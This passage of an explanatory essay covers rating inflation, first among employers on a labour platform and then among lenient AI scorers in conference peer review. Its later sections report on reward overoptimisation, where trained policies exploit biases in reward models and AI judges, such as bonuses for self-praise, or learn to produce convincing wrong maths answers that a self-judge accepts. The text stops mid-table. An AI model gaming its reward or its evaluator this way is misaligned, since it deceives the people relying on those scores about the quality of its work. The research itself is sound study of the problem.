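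But good ratings lose value too, and an employer deciding between the two ratings cares about the difference in value between them. Suppose low-quality workers turn out terrible work one time in ten, with the other numbers as before. When every employer is honest, a worker with a good rating has an 80% chance of being high-quality and a worker with a bad rating has a 20% chance, a difference of 60 percentage points. As more employers lie about merely bad work, the difference falls to about 41 points, then rises to 53 when all of them lie and the chances are 53% and zero. It would end up above 60 only if low-quality workers produced terrible work more than a third of the time, which the appendix rules out by restricting this probability to less than $q_L$, 0.2 here.

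This version has three levels of work but still only two ratings. The spiral is easier to get with more ratings, because a middling score can then change its meaning. Take 100 workers, half of them high-quality. Forty do flawless work, thirty do decent work and thirty do poor work, and strict employers give them five, four and three stars. Later, employers move everyone up a star where they can:

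| | Five stars | Four stars | Three stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict employers | 40 workers, 32 high-quality (80%) | 30 workers, 15 high-quality (50%) | 30 workers, 3 high-quality (10%) |
| Lenient employers | 70 workers, 47 high-quality (67%) | 30 workers, 3 high-quality (10%) | none |

When employers rate strictly, getting four stars instead of five lowers a worker's apparent chance of being high-quality by 30 percentage points. When they rate leniently, the drop is 57 points, because four stars now go to workers whose work was poor. An employer who thinks a job was decent, and would once have given it four stars, would now do the worker almost twice as much harm with that rating, so the employer rounds up to five.

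So the verbal account is plausible for a five-star scale, but the published equations don't establish it. The 2020 draft also doesn't estimate how much income a four-star rating cost a worker in 2007 compared with 2015, which would test the account directly. Evidence from eBay suggests that bad ratings can be very harmful where they are rare. Cabral and Hortaçsu found in 2010 that a seller's weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8% after the first negative rating. But the size of the penalty on one site doesn't show whether it had grown.

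### The release of private ratings in 2015

Filippas and colleagues used a change on the labour platform to test whether employers respond to the harm their ratings do. In March 2015 the platform announced that it would show a new score on each worker's profile, computed from the private ratings that had until then been hidden from workers and other employers.

To protect employers, the platform released ratings in batches. A worker's score changed only after five more employers had rated the worker, so the worker couldn't tell which employer had given which rating, unless all five had given the lowest rating or all five had given the highest.

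Because of the batches, a worker couldn't trace a bad private rating to an employer, even though it could now harm the worker's prospects. Private ratings should therefore have risen if employers disliked harming workers, but employers who had been generous in public only to avoid retaliation would have had no reason to become more generous in private.

The ratings did rise immediately after the release. Better work would also have raised them, so Filippas and colleagues again compared the ratings with predictions from written reviews, this time using a model trained on reviews from shortly before the release. Actual and predicted ratings were close before the release, but afterwards the actual ratings rose while the predicted ones hardly changed.

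Across all 899,842 contracts, the difference grew by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. Busy employers and workers count many times in that sample, so the researchers repeated the estimate with only those who had fewer than 25 contracts and found 0.17 points. Comparing each employer with their own earlier ratings gave 0.14 points, which rules out the explanation that generous employers had replaced strict ones.

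In the researchers' preferred estimate, the effect is an immediate jump of 0.067 points and a further rise of 0.011 points a month, which adds up to about 0.2 points after a year. This is a small change. Filippas and colleagues calculate that 0.13 points is about 8% of the standard deviation of the difference, which would make 0.2 points about an eighth of it. But average private ratings were already above 9, so there was limited room for a larger increase.

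Filippas and colleagues noted in 2019 that at this rate the average would reach the maximum about seven years after the release. That projection assumes a constant rate of increase, but in their own model the rise slows and then stops.

The platform made the change for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group of employers whose ratings stayed private. The predictions from the text have to serve as the comparison and, as in the long-run estimates, they may miss part of a real improvement. Some improvement is likely, because the platform meant the new score to help employers hire better. This improvement can hardly explain the immediate jump, though, because many employers who gave ratings in the first weeks must have chosen their workers before the new score existed. It could explain more of the slow rise that followed.

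### Guilt, retaliation or requests from workers

Filippas and colleagues conclude from the release that raters avoid giving low ratings largely out of guilt, which grows with the harm a rating does. In a summary of the published article, they attribute the pressure to give high ratings to raters' "desire to not harm the rated seller".

Other evidence also suggests that retaliation accounts for at most a small part of rating inflation. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* describes an experiment on Airbnb that hid each review until both the guest and the host had submitted one. In the control group, reviews appeared immediately, so whoever reviewed second could answer a bad review with another. Hiding the reviews reduced retaliation but lowered ratings only slightly. Filippas and colleagues, citing a 2019 version of the study, put the fall in five-star ratings at 1.2%.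 Ratings on the labour platform also inflated, even though it had hidden them in this way from the start.

Still, the release of the private ratings also fits an explanation that relies less on guilt. Once those ratings counted, workers had a reason to ask for high ones, as the 2019 version pointed out. A worker might end a project with a message saying that a rating below nine would hurt them. Batching does little to prevent this, since the worker applies the pressure before the employer rates and doesn't need to know the result. Filippas and colleagues raise this explanation in the 2020 draft and leave it open.

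Such a message could raise ratings by making the employer uncomfortable about refusing a direct request, or by informing the employer that private ratings now affect the worker's income. An employer who gives a higher rating because of that information is acting out of concern for the worker, as the model assumes, whereas discomfort is a different cause.

The timing is consistent with both explanations. Ratings could have jumped immediately and then risen slowly because employers read the announcement and gradually adjusted to each other's ratings, or because some workers began asking straight away and others copied them. A better test would compare employers who received such a request with similar employers who didn't. If private ratings rose equally in both groups, requests couldn't be the cause.

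The episode is fairly strong evidence that employers rate more generously when a rating has consequences for the worker, even if the worker can't find out who gave it. This is a problem for platforms, because the ratings that have consequences are the ones buyers pay attention to.

### Scales with words in place of numbers

The obvious fixes don't remove raters' reason to avoid low scores. A platform could add a sixth star or more categories, but Filippas and colleagues expect this to help only for a while, because raters would eventually give the new top score as freely as the old one. Limiting the number of top scores would work in principle. The US Army, for example, lets senior raters call no more than half of the officers they rate "most qualified". But a marketplace would find such a limit hard to enforce, because an employer who hires one programmer in March and another in September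 has no group to rank.

Another option is to define the scores with descriptions that have a meaning of their own, such as "the best I have ever hired." A five has no fixed standard for how good a job must be, so employers infer its meaning from how others use it, and that meaning can drift.

Garg and Johari tested this idea in a randomised trial on an online labour market. The platform added a question to its feedback form and randomly varied the wording and possible answers between employers. Some employers rated the worker on a numerical scale. Others chose among descriptive words or phrases, most of them positive, so they could pick one below the top without insulting the worker. Ratings on the verbal scales were much less concentrated at the top and more informative about workers' quality.

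In the model by Filippas and colleagues, a verbal scale could work by raising $b$, the benefit of honesty, because calling an average worker the best one ever hired is plainly false, while giving five stars for an average job is a courtesy. In the example above, doubling $b$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the share of honest employers from 43% to 71%. A verbal scale could also reduce the penalty, because being described as "good" hurts a worker less than getting three stars out of five. The trial's main result fits both mechanisms.

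A scale that starts out informative may not stay that way, and ratings on the labour market rose over years. Garg and Johari saw no visible inflation on the new scales over 90 days, which is encouraging but not strong evidence that the scales will stay informative. After the private ratings were released in 2015, the slow part of the rise was only 0.011 points a month on a ten-point scale. At that pace, ratings would rise about 0.03 points in three months, which would be easy to miss.

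In the trial, ratings rose slowly among employers who rated often. Those employers had the most opportunities to get used to the new scale and to see that a less than glowing answer could matter to someone. They may also have become better at hiring, so that some of their higher ratings were deserved. If the rise does reflect lower standards, descriptive wording slows inflation without stopping it, and most employers in the trial hadn't rated enough workers for the inflation to show.

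## Lenient AI scores and the changing mix of reviewers

AI scorers often give the same work higher scores than people do. This leniency isn't inflation if it stays constant, but the average score can still rise as lenient scorers replace stricter ones, even if no scorer changes its standard.

Scientific peer review provides good evidence on whether AI systems score more leniently than people, because both often score the same papers. Most of the data come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Usually three or four researchers review each submission and give it an overall score. An area chair then weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection in a meta-review. ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, which few conferences do.

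### Reviewers who use AI

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimates that reviewers used AI assistance to write at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers ran a commercial detector of AI text on all 28,028 reviews, then subtracted the share of pre-ChatGPT reviews that it wrongly flagged.

AI-assisted reviews scored the same paper 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews, on a scale from 1 to 10. When another human reviewer had given the paper the lowest possible score, the difference was 0.45 points. Among borderline papers, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one.

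Easygoing or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI, so these differences don't prove that it made anyone more generous. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* with a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Some reviewers had to work without AI, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. On 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale.

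The experiment can't rule out that AI has a moderate effect on scores, because many reviewers ignored the ban. A detector classified 48% of reviews as human-written in the group banned from using AI and 35% in the other group, so the policy changed the use of AI in only about 13 of every 100 reviews. Even if AI raised each of those 13 scores by half a point, the two groups' averages would differ by about 0.065, which is within the experiment's margin of error of about 0.07.

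### Reviews written entirely by AI

Scores are much higher when a model writes the whole review and chooses the score. In August 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues) compared human and AI scores for 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The team had saved the original submissions, so the models read the same versions as the human reviewers.

| Scorer | Average score | Accepted minus rejected papers | Rank correlation with human scores |
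| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human reviewers | 4.3 | 1.53 | – |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

GPT-5's scores are lenient but informative. GPT-5 ranked the papers somewhat as people did, and subtracting 2.5 points from each of its scores would make its average match theirs. A similar correction would not help with Llama, which gave almost every paper an 8. The human scores have an advantage in the third column because area chairs used them to make the decisions.

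Asking AI reviewers to be strict doesn't necessarily remove their leniency. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) told their AI reviewers to keep "incredibly high standards" and to let only the best papers through. On 60 ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-5.1 still gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. The AI scores also had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores, much weaker than GPT-5's in the comparison by Fichtl and colleagues. Their models wrote each part of the review in turn and had the conference's guidelines, which may have helped.

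Baumann and colleagues also looked at 8,015 papers that had received both human and AI-generated reviews at the conference itself. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. This gap probably exaggerates how much better the human scores are, because the organisers told area chairs which reviews two detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated (ICLR, 2026), and the chairs may have given those reviews less weight.

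AI reviews can be lenient even when the overall recommendation is fixed in advance. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) had models review papers from NeurIPS 2022, a conference whose reviewers finished before ChatGPT came out. They told the models which decision a human reviewer had recommended. The models still gave higher marks for soundness, presentation and contribution than human reviewers who made the same overall recommendation.

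### Weak papers gain the most

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) compared human reviews with AI-assisted reviews and with reviews written entirely by AI. On 10,945 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews gave 0.24 points more than human reviews of the same paper, or 0.34 points more if the paper contained a substantial amount of AI text. The researchers also had an older model, GPT-4o, review 540 papers from ICLR 2025 by itself. Its scores were 1.6 points higher than the human ones, or 2.2 points higher if the paper contained a substantial amount of AI text.

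The difference from human scores is therefore about 85% smaller when a person submits the review. Many of these reviewers may never have asked a model for a score, so the smaller difference doesn't show that people correct most of a model's leniency. Sharma and colleagues count a review as AI-assisted if they estimate that more than 15% of its text comes from AI, which can include reviews where a model only polished the wording. At ICML 2026, polishing text was the most common use that reviewers reported, followed by understanding the paper.

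To see which papers benefited, Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality and compared the scores from the other reviews. When the set-aside review gave a paper 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews scored it about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones did. The scores were almost the same for better papers. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, so its scores also exceeded human scores most on weak papers.

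A model's leniency therefore depends partly on the quality of the papers it scores. If GPT-4o gives every paper about 6.5, it will look very lenient at a conference where most submissions are weak and much less lenient at one where most are good. If papers get worse from one year to the next, AI scores can become more lenient relative to human scores even when the average AI score hardly changes.

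### Judges that accept wrong answers

Leniency towards weak work also appears in tasks where an answer is either valid or invalid. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models comment on 366 faulty Python programs from a high-school course. All 14 then judged whether each comment was valid, and human experts checked the comments from six of the models. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments, but they also accepted more than 75% of the invalid ones.

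Overall accuracy can hide this problem when wrong answers are rare. Only about 7.5% of the checked comments were invalid. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 comments, it will accept 888 of the 925 valid ones and about 56 of the 75 invalid ones. It will be right 91% of the time and accept 94.4% of all comments, close to the 92.5% that are valid. If half of the comments were invalid, the same judge would still accept 85.5% of them all.

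This kind of leniency also hides improvement. If $g$ is the true share of valid answers, the share that the judge accepts is

$$0.96\,g + 0.75\,(1-g) = 0.75 + 0.21\,g.$$

When $g$ rises from 50% to 60%, the acceptance rate rises only from 85.5% to 87.6%. A lenient judge's acceptance rate therefore rises less than the real quality does, even when its error rates are constant. The calculation assumes wrong answers stay equally hard to catch, which may not hold if the model that writes them changes.

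Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Adding more judges did not help much. A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected just 19.2% of the invalid comments, and a rule that let any four judges veto a comment raised this to 30.9%. The study covers a single task, so these rates may not apply to other kinds of answers.

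### AI scorers that are harsher than people

Some AI scorers are too generous with bad work and too strict with good work. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested how models score a screening test for cognitive impairment, in which patients draw a clock and clinicians score the drawing from 0 to 5. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet all tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to drawings that deserved a 5. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each score, didn't remove this tendency. These errors can cancel out, so a model could match the human average and still misjudge the best and worst drawings.

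Other AI scorers are harsher than people on average. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI judges with human raters on seven sets of texts with graded marks. On six of the seven, three language models and a specialised classifier called Jev all gave lower average marks than people did. The difference was largest for essays by learners of English, where 36.3% of the human marks were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the marks from any of these judges.

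The researchers made the human marks somewhat more generous by rounding up whenever the raters' average fell halfway between two levels, as it did for almost half of the essay marks. Not all AI essay graders are harsh, either. A newer classifier, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human essay marks about as often as individual raters did.

The same model can be lenient in one role and harsh in another. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the existing reviews of 230 ICLR papers and asked it to write the meta-reviews. It recommended accepting 19.1% of the papers, whereas the conference had accepted 46.5%. Yet as a reviewer, GPT-4o had given most weak papers a 6 or 7. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it may interpret the labels on the scale too literally. The official label for an 8 is "accept", but reviewers generally regard it as a very good score. A model that treats 8 as the normal score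 for an acceptable paper would score too generously as a reviewer and, as a meta-reviewer, treat human reviewers' scores as too low for acceptance.

Leniency is therefore common among AI scorers, but it depends on the model, the task and the quality of the work.

### When lenient reviewers replace strict ones

Suppose human reviewers would give a set of papers an average score of $h$, and AI reviewers would give the same papers $h + d$. If AI writes a share $s$ of the reviews, the overall average is

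$$(1-s)\,h + s\,(h+d) = h + s\,d.$$

The average is higher by the AI share times the offset, $d$. For ICLR 2024, with a share of 15.8% and an offset of 0.14, the difference is about 0.02 points, too small to notice.

AI may have had a much larger effect at ICLR 2026. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classified 15,899 reviews as written entirely by AI and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Emi works for the company that makes the detector, but a check on reviews from 2022 didn't misclassify any human review as fully AI-generated. GPT-5's scores in the comparison by Fichtl and colleagues were 2.5 points above the human ones. If the fully AI-generated reviews had the same offset, they would raise the average by

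$$0.21 \times 2.5 \approx 0.5 \text{ points}.$$

The offset is the uncertain part of this estimate. Emi found that scores increased with AI involvement, but that comparison doesn't control for which paper was reviewed. Reviewers who submitted AI-generated text may also have chosen the score themselves. With the offset from 2024, the same 21% of reviews would add only 0.03 points.

An increase of this kind is a composition change. It continues only while the AI share grows, and it can't exceed $d$ even if AI writes every review, whereas falling standards can raise scores all the way to the top of the scale. Separate averages for human and AI reviewers of the same papers would distinguish the two, because a composition change leaves both averages unchanged. Resubmitting an old paper wouldn't, because its expected score would also rise with a larger share of lenient reviewers.

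Even a small effect on the average can matter a great deal to individual authors. If one of a paper's four reviewers is an AI system with an offset of 2.5, the paper's average rises by about 0.6 points, while a similar paper with four human reviewers gains nothing. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses a simple model in which ICLR 2026 accepted the papers with the highest averages. In that model, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's score by one level (two points) would reverse the decision for about 30% of submissions.

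### Did average scores at ICLR rise?

The yearly averages don't show a rise. Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics* lists these figures, which are averages over papers of each paper's mean score:

| Year | Average score | Levels on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 5.32 | 1 to 10 |
| 2019 | 5.29 | 1 to 10 |
| 2020 | 4.16 | 1, 3, 6, 8 |
| 2021 | 5.34 | – |
| 2022 | 5.18 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 |
| 2023 | 5.13 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 |
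| 2024 | 5.11 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 |
| 2025 | 5.12 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 |
| 2026 | 4.21 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |

The years from 2022 to 2025 are the easiest to compare because the scale stayed the same. The average score fell slightly, even though AI-assisted reviews became common. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 27% of reviews were AI-assisted in 2025. If these reviews scored 0.24 to 0.34 points higher, they should have raised the average by only 0.06 to 0.09 points. A small decline in submission quality or slightly stricter human reviewers could cancel that increase.

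Much of the apparent drop in 2026 comes from the new scale. The three levels below 6 used to be 1, 3 and 5, and are now 0, 2 and 4. According to the yearly score counts in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026), about 54% of the 2025 scores were below 6. If reviewers had used the new levels the same way in 2025, each of those scores would have been one point lower, and the average would have been about 4.6 instead of 5.12.

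That still leaves the 2026 average about 0.4 points lower. ICLR reports that someone exploited a security flaw during the discussion period and released the identities of many authors and reviewers. The organisers then reset all scores to what they were before the authors replied, so the 2026 average lacks the changes reviewers normally make after reading the replies. Sharma and colleagues cite research in which 75 to 81% of ICLR reviews kept their original score. If nearly all the others rose by one level, or two points, the average would rise by 0.4 to 0.5 points. In practice some reviewers lower their scores, so the reset probably explains only part of the remaining difference.

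The 2026 figures therefore show no sign of the half-point increase that fully AI-generated reviews could have caused, but they don't rule it out. The number of submissions rose from 11,672 to 19,809 in one year, and a larger share of weak papers could have lowered the human scores by a similar amount.

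## Rising scores from a scorer that does not change

A reward model with fixed weights always gives the same score to the same question and answer, so it can't cause rating inflation. Its average score can still rise if the policy starts writing different answers, whether or not they are better.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality $q$, the judge's bias $b$ for or against that answer, and random noise. The noise averages out over many answers, which leaves

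$$\Delta(\text{average score}) = \Delta(\text{average } q) + \Delta(\text{average } b).$$

The average bias can grow even if the judge stays the same, because the bias depends on the answer being scored. When the bias grows while quality stalls or falls, this is reward overoptimisation, which many researchers call "reward hacking".

### How steady is an unchanged judge?

An AI judge is less consistent than a reward model because it usually chooses its words partly at random, with the amount of randomness set by a parameter called temperature. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. Yagubyan chose pairs of nearly equal quality and shuffled the order of the answers, so the figure is probably higher than for ordinary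 comparisons. At temperature zero, which removes the deliberate randomness, the verdicts were more consistent but not identical.

Stronger models vary too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models each marked the same Thai bar-exam answers three times at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus gave almost the same marks each time, while marks from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro typically varied by a fraction of a mark.

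This noise can't produce a lasting rise in an average over many answers. If single scores vary by half a point, the average of 1,000 scores varies by only about 0.016 points. But averaging repeated scores doesn't remove a bias. In Sunkavalli's essay study, averaging made each judge's marks more reproducible but no more accurate.

Noise raises scores when someone keeps only the highest. If five answers each deserve a 7 and the judge's scores vary with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest of the five scores will be about 7.6 on average. If the judge scores the winning answer again, the new score will average 7. Rescoring therefore exposes a rise caused by noise, but not one caused by bias, because the judge has the same bias the second time.

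### Proxy scores and gold scores

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can adapt to a fixed reward model before the answers get worse. Human raters would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold scores. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which supplied the proxy scores. They optimised a policy for the proxy score and used the gold score only to check the results.

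At first both scores rose. After a while the gold score peaked and began to fall, while the proxy score kept rising.

To compare runs, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL} = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the optimised one. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-N sampling it is simply $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The researchers defined the distance $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and found that these curves fit the gold score's gain:

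$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how quickly the answers improve at first and $\beta$ is how strongly the scorer's errors pull them back. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the curve for reinforcement learning (RL) peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-N sampling would give:

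| Answers sampled, N | KL divergence | Distance, $d$ | Gain in gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

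Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point for the same gain, so distances aren't directly comparable between the two methods. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. It had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

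Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold scores. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. An answer that scores one point above average on the proxy is then, on average, better by only

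$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points. If the two variances are equal, half of every extra proxy point is real. But half a point is still an improvement, so this kind of error can't make the gold score fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may have learned to score longer answers higher. The policy can then write answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where more text no longer improves them.

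One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

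The gold score in these experiments comes from another model, so the curves show how a proxy diverges from that model, not directly from what people want. Similar curves have appeared with other scorers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too.

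Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement, because the data contain too little information about which answers are better.

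They tested how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so it is less certain which formula is right than that growth is slow. If the gain is proportional to the square root of $\log M$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. More data therefore postpones overoptimisation, but each further delay requires a rapidly growing number of comparisons.

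### AI judges with fixed checklists

The same rise and fall occurs when the scorer is an AI judge that checks answers against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions.

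The scores from both judges rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 it had dropped to about 28%, while the score from GPT-4o-mini had risen to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

GPT-4o-mini's leniency can't explain this on its own. A judge that always scored answers 30 points too high would still give lower scores as the answers got worse. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge could have its own errors that grow as the answers change.

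Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this risk by using a panel of three strong models from different companies. At each checkpoint, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

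A better judge therefore leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit, but it can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. Judges given the rubric preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of the medical questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, so adding material usually raised the score.

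An error in the scorer doesn't always lead to overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues added a bias to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, so that they knew exactly which part of the score was undeserved. They tried four biases on each of two sets of tasks. In six of the eight cases the policy learned to earn the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two it didn't learn this during the run. Wang and colleagues suggest that it rarely wrote the kind of answer that earned the bonus, and so had little chance to learn from it.

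### More convincing wrong answers

All but the last of these experiments used a second model to measure quality. Mathematics problems offer a firmer check because the final answer is either right or wrong. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used them to test what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts.

Zhou's main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small 4-billion-parameter model, and GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then accepted or rejected each answer without a reference answer, and training made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. Zhou limited the model to a final answer and a short explanation, without its usual long reasoning. This kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

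Zhou checked every final answer against the correct one, but never gave the results to the model, either as judge or as policy. Zhou could therefore compare any rise in the judge's pass rate, the share of answers it accepts, with the change in actual accuracy.

After two rounds, the judge accepted 93.8% of answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 71.6%, on average over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

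### Where the gap comes from

Let $g$ be the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is

$$p = g\,t + (1-g)\,f.$$

Before training, $g$ was 0.209, $t$ was 0.964 and $f$ was 0.651, so

$$p = 0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 \approx 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716,$$

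which matches the measured pass rate. Nearly three quarters of the accepted answers were already wrong. Subtracting $g$ from both sides of the formula gives the gap between the pass rate and the accuracy:

$$p - g = (1-g)\,f - g\,(1-t).$$

The first term is the wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second is the right answers it rejects. The gap was 0.507 before training and 0.735 afterwards. So about 0.51 of the final gap is leniency that existed before training, and the remaining 0.23 arose during training.

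Accuracy hardly changed and the judge already accepted nearly all correct answers, so almost all of the increase must come from $f$. In one of the three runs, $f$ rose from 0.651 to 0.906. About 80% of the answers were wrong, so this added roughly 0.2 to the pass rate.

Since $f$ can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-g$, the share of answers that are wrong. With a starting accuracy of 0.209, that limit was 0.791, and two rounds of training brought the gap to 93% of it.

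### Did the judge change or the answers?

The same model wrote and judged the answers, so training could also have inflated its ratings by making it a more lenient judge. To test this, Zhou had the model from before training judge wrong answers written before and after training. On a subset of 128 test questions, this fixed judge accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. The number of wrong answers had barely changed.

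This places the change in the answers. About 30% of the later answers on this subset were right. If the original judge accepted 96.5% of those, it would accept

$$0.30 \times 0.965 + 0.70 \times 0.89 \approx 0.91$$

of all the answers. The pass rate that Zhou reports for this subset after training is also 0.91, so the new answers are enough to explain the rise without any loosening of the judge's standard.

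A false-positive rate depends on both the judge and how convincing the wrong answers are. Here it rose by 24 percentage points while the judge stayed the same. The newly accepted answers were somewhat shorter than before and no more elaborate, with a tidy structure and wrong arithmetic.

A control experiment links the effect to the judge's verdicts. Zhou repeated the training with the same questions and method, but rewarded the policy for correct final answers. The gap then barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

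Zhou also produced the effect without training anything. Qwen3-1.7B, an even smaller model, wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems, then acted as the judge to choose among them. With one solution per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 0.20. With the highest-rated of 16, the gap was 0.59, though the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Neither the policy nor the judge changed, so the wider gap came entirely from selecting answers that the judge overrates.

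### Other judges accept the same errors

If the policy had merely learned one model's quirks, a different judge should have caught the new errors. Zhou had other models score the answers from one of the runs:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Right answers accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
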